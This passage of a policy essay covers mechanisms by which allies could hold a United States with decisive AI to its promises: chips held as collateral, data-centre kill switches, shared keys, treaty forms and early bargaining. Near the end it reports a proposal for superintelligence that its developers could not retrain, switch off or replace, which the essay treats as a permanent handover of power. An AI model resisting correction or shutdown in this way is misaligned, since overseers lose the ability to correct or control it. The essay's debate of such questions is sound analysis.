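A government could also avoid the system by making chips without the extra processor. Allies are well placed to notice this because they supply much of the industry. As Chatham House points out, ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract chipmaker. If the Dutch and Taiwanese governments tracked where the machines went and how many chips were made, they could estimate how many chips the United States had not declared. Their estimates would become less reliable as production moved to American factories.

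Patell and Guest's most speculative proposals would limit weapons directly. An "active shield" is a weapon that works only after an adversary has attacked, so its owner cannot use it to strike first. It would have to recognise attacks on allies too, or the United States could not use it to defend Estonia, and it would have to be hard for its owner or its enemies to fool. A simpler lock would disable a weapon in certain places, but a lock that kept American missiles from working over Greenland would also keep them from defending it.

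Another proposal, automatic degradation, would shut down key American assets, such as military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. This would raise both q and the punishment, c, in the inequality, because nobody would have to decide to impose the punishment. The Iran nuclear deal had a similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and they did return in September 2025. But a state with decisive AI might be able to disable such a mechanism, and an enemy could try to trigger it with false evidence.

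### AI chips as collateral

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds property and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. The power shift problem makes money poor collateral, and an aggressive government could wait to break its promise until it got the money back.

Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead. The United States would house a large number of them in a country it had little control over and use them remotely, so it would never need to bring them home. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

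Suppose again that the gain from a breach is 50, the expected punishment is 8 and no institution can block the breach. The threat to the chips then has to add at least 42 to the expected loss.

| Situation | Chance that the host acts in time | Value the chips must have |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to retake the chips | 80% | 52.5 |
| The United States tries to retake them | 40% | 105 |
| It tries to retake them, but a veto stops half of all breaches | 40% | 42.5 |

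The scheme's main weakness, shown in the second row, is that a government with decisive AI might raid the data centre or disable the host's systems. The chips would therefore have to be worth more than twice the gain from the breach. The third row shows why combining measures helps.

The host's one advantage is that it only needs to destroy the chips. The United States would have to move against the partner and the host at the same time, which would be harder if several countries held the chips. The collateral would lose value as better chips appeared, so the United States would have to keep adding chips. If chips worth 60 lost a third of their value in a year, they would be worth 40, which is too little even if nobody tried to retake them.

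The governments would also have to agree on who could seize the chips and on what evidence. If Denmark were both the host and the victim, it would be judging its own case, and might threaten to destroy the chips in an ordinary trade dispute. A neutral host would be less tempted, but might not want to anger the United States on Denmark's behalf. Inspectors could count the chips in the building, but could not easily tell how much computing power the United States had elsewhere. The main risks for the United States would be that the chips were wrongly seized, or that foreigners with access to them stole the models running on them. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of control today.

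Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes further. It suggests that middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea eventually demand kill switches on data centres inside the United States, so they could destroy the centres if Washington cut off their access to AI. But these switches might be easier for an American government to disable than chips abroad, and few voters would want foreign governments to have them.

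### Shared control and partners' own AI

Joint control could prevent a breach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes proposals for countries to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding one. Without such keys, Finke expects a treaty to bind the great powers mainly through their reputations. A partner with a key would itself be a veto player and would not have to rely on Congress. A key would be harder to take away than Britain's written veto over the atomic bomb, but its holder could also use it to demand favours or block harmless American research.

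A partner country can develop its own AI without relying on an American promise or verifying another country's conduct. Doing so lowers g, the gain from a breach, because a country that can protect its networks and run its hospitals without American models is harder to coerce. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China in every part of the industry, and recommends building enough shared capacity in the most important areas to keep dependence from becoming subordination.

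In July 2026 the European Commission offered up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven large AI computing centres. By comparison, Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Japan's Noetra project has 44 investors and aims to build models for robots and industry, but it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The United States could therefore undo some of the independence such projects offer by refusing to supply chips or restricting their use.

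Partners could also write their own rules for AI companies. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. Partners' rules might improve the products they buy, but would not restrain the American government. Schwab and colleagues report the analyst Anton Leicht's view that international instruments cannot bind Washington either, because it regards control over its own AI as a strategic necessity.

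### Comparing forms of promise

A weaker partner can ask for a promise in several forms, which differ in how easily the United States could escape from them.

| Form | Who can undo it | What the partner can check | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement | The president, at any time | The words, and any open breach | Adds a small political cost |
| Executive agreement | The current president or the next one | The text, if it is public | Makes the promise more specific |
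| Statute | Congress, by passing another law; a president may also ignore it | The text and any court cases | Can require consent or block money, which lowers r |
| Treaty | Usually the president, after any notice period | The text, the Senate vote and formal withdrawal | Shows broad support and may give warning |
| Physical control | Whoever can retake or replace the asset | The asset itself | Can lower r or g, or raise c |

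The first four measures depend on the American government obeying its own rules, so they give little protection against a secret breach. They can still be useful if their terms are precise. Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to write guarantees of access to AI into bilateral agreements, along with the conditions for suspending that access. A government that then cut off access for another reason would find it harder to deny breaking the agreement.

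Notice periods also help if the partner can use the time. For a treaty limiting AI development, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. Most of the 86 international agreements in Finke's comparison require longer notice. A gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months to build under the fastest current plan, so a partner given four months' notice probably could not replace American computing power before losing access to it.

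A partner would therefore do best to combine a statute with something it physically holds. The statute would make an open breach harder and give American legislators and courts a reason to intervene. Physical control would offer some protection if a breach was secret or the president ignored the law.

### Whether to bargain early

Forethought argues that middle powers should bargain now, because the United States needs their support and chipmaking equipment to compete with China, and they will have less to offer as the American lead grows. It recommends that they first secure access to the best models on the same terms as American companies. To strengthen their position, they could host data centres, invest in AI companies and use AI widely. As a fallback, it recommends that they press for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to be designed to refuse to help the United States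 crush them.

The fallback would require the United States to be unable to retrain, switch off or replace the AI. In effect, people would have to give it military and political power permanently. Forethought acknowledges that this may seem insane to Americans, and compares verifying it to predicting who would win a civil war.

Promises from early bargaining are also especially vulnerable to the power shift problem. A promise that the United States makes because it needs Dutch machines might have to last after it stops needing them, when the Netherlands may have lost its leverage. Suppose losing the machines would do 10 units of harm to the United States today, but only 2 once AI can design replacements. The threat of withholding them could then deter the United States from breaking its promise for a gain of up to 10 today, but only up to 2 later.

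Partners should bargain early, while they have leverage, and use it to obtain things that will still protect them once it is gone. A data centre on their own territory, a stock of chips or a copy of a powerful model would protect them better than a general assurance of future access. These would become outdated, so partners would also need the engineers and electricity to keep improving them. This resembles Fearon's remedy of giving away some strength.

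Forethought's plan also depends on a credible threat to supply China if the United States refuses access. Washington might reasonably dismiss this threat, because Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for protection and Taiwan on American help against China itself. Brookings advises against using supply chains to apply pressure because this would invite confrontation. It prefers to make mutual dependence more visible and better organised.

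Washington may resist even an independent effort by its allies. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, South Korea and the EU. The draft said that members could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter, but the wording was broad enough to cover an independent effort by allies.

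### The American case against binding itself

American officials have reasons to resist these measures, including a desire to keep their flexibility. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that relied on voluntary cooperation with companies. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) explains that the order ruled out mandatory licensing and cut the government's early access to some new models from the 90 days in an earlier draft to no more than 30. Days later, a memorandum called for faster adoption of AI in national security. An administration that will not require licences from its own companies is unlikely to share control of its weapons with foreign governments.

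Inspections could also reveal how to build better AI or where American defences are weak. Delay could help China. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a four-month delay that affected only the United States would use up more than half the lead. American allies have reason to take this risk seriously, because many of them would be worse off if China obtained decisive AI first.

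Patell and Guest reply that restraint serves American interests by making a preventive war less likely. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to maximise its chance of winning. The argument about preventive war applies less to allies. Patell and Guest also recognise that once the United States has shown it can bind itself, other governments may demand commitments it has good reason to refuse.

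These objections are strongest against shared keys, locks on weapons and intrusive inspections. They are weaker against fuller notice to Congress, which could increase leaks but would not slow any AI laboratory. Forethought argues that giving up the power to control other countries is a small sacrifice for a government that does not want to use it. A ban on spending money to seize an ally's territory would reveal no secrets and would not help China build AI. If an administration opposed even such a ban, its allies could reasonably suspect that it wanted to keep the option of seizing territory.
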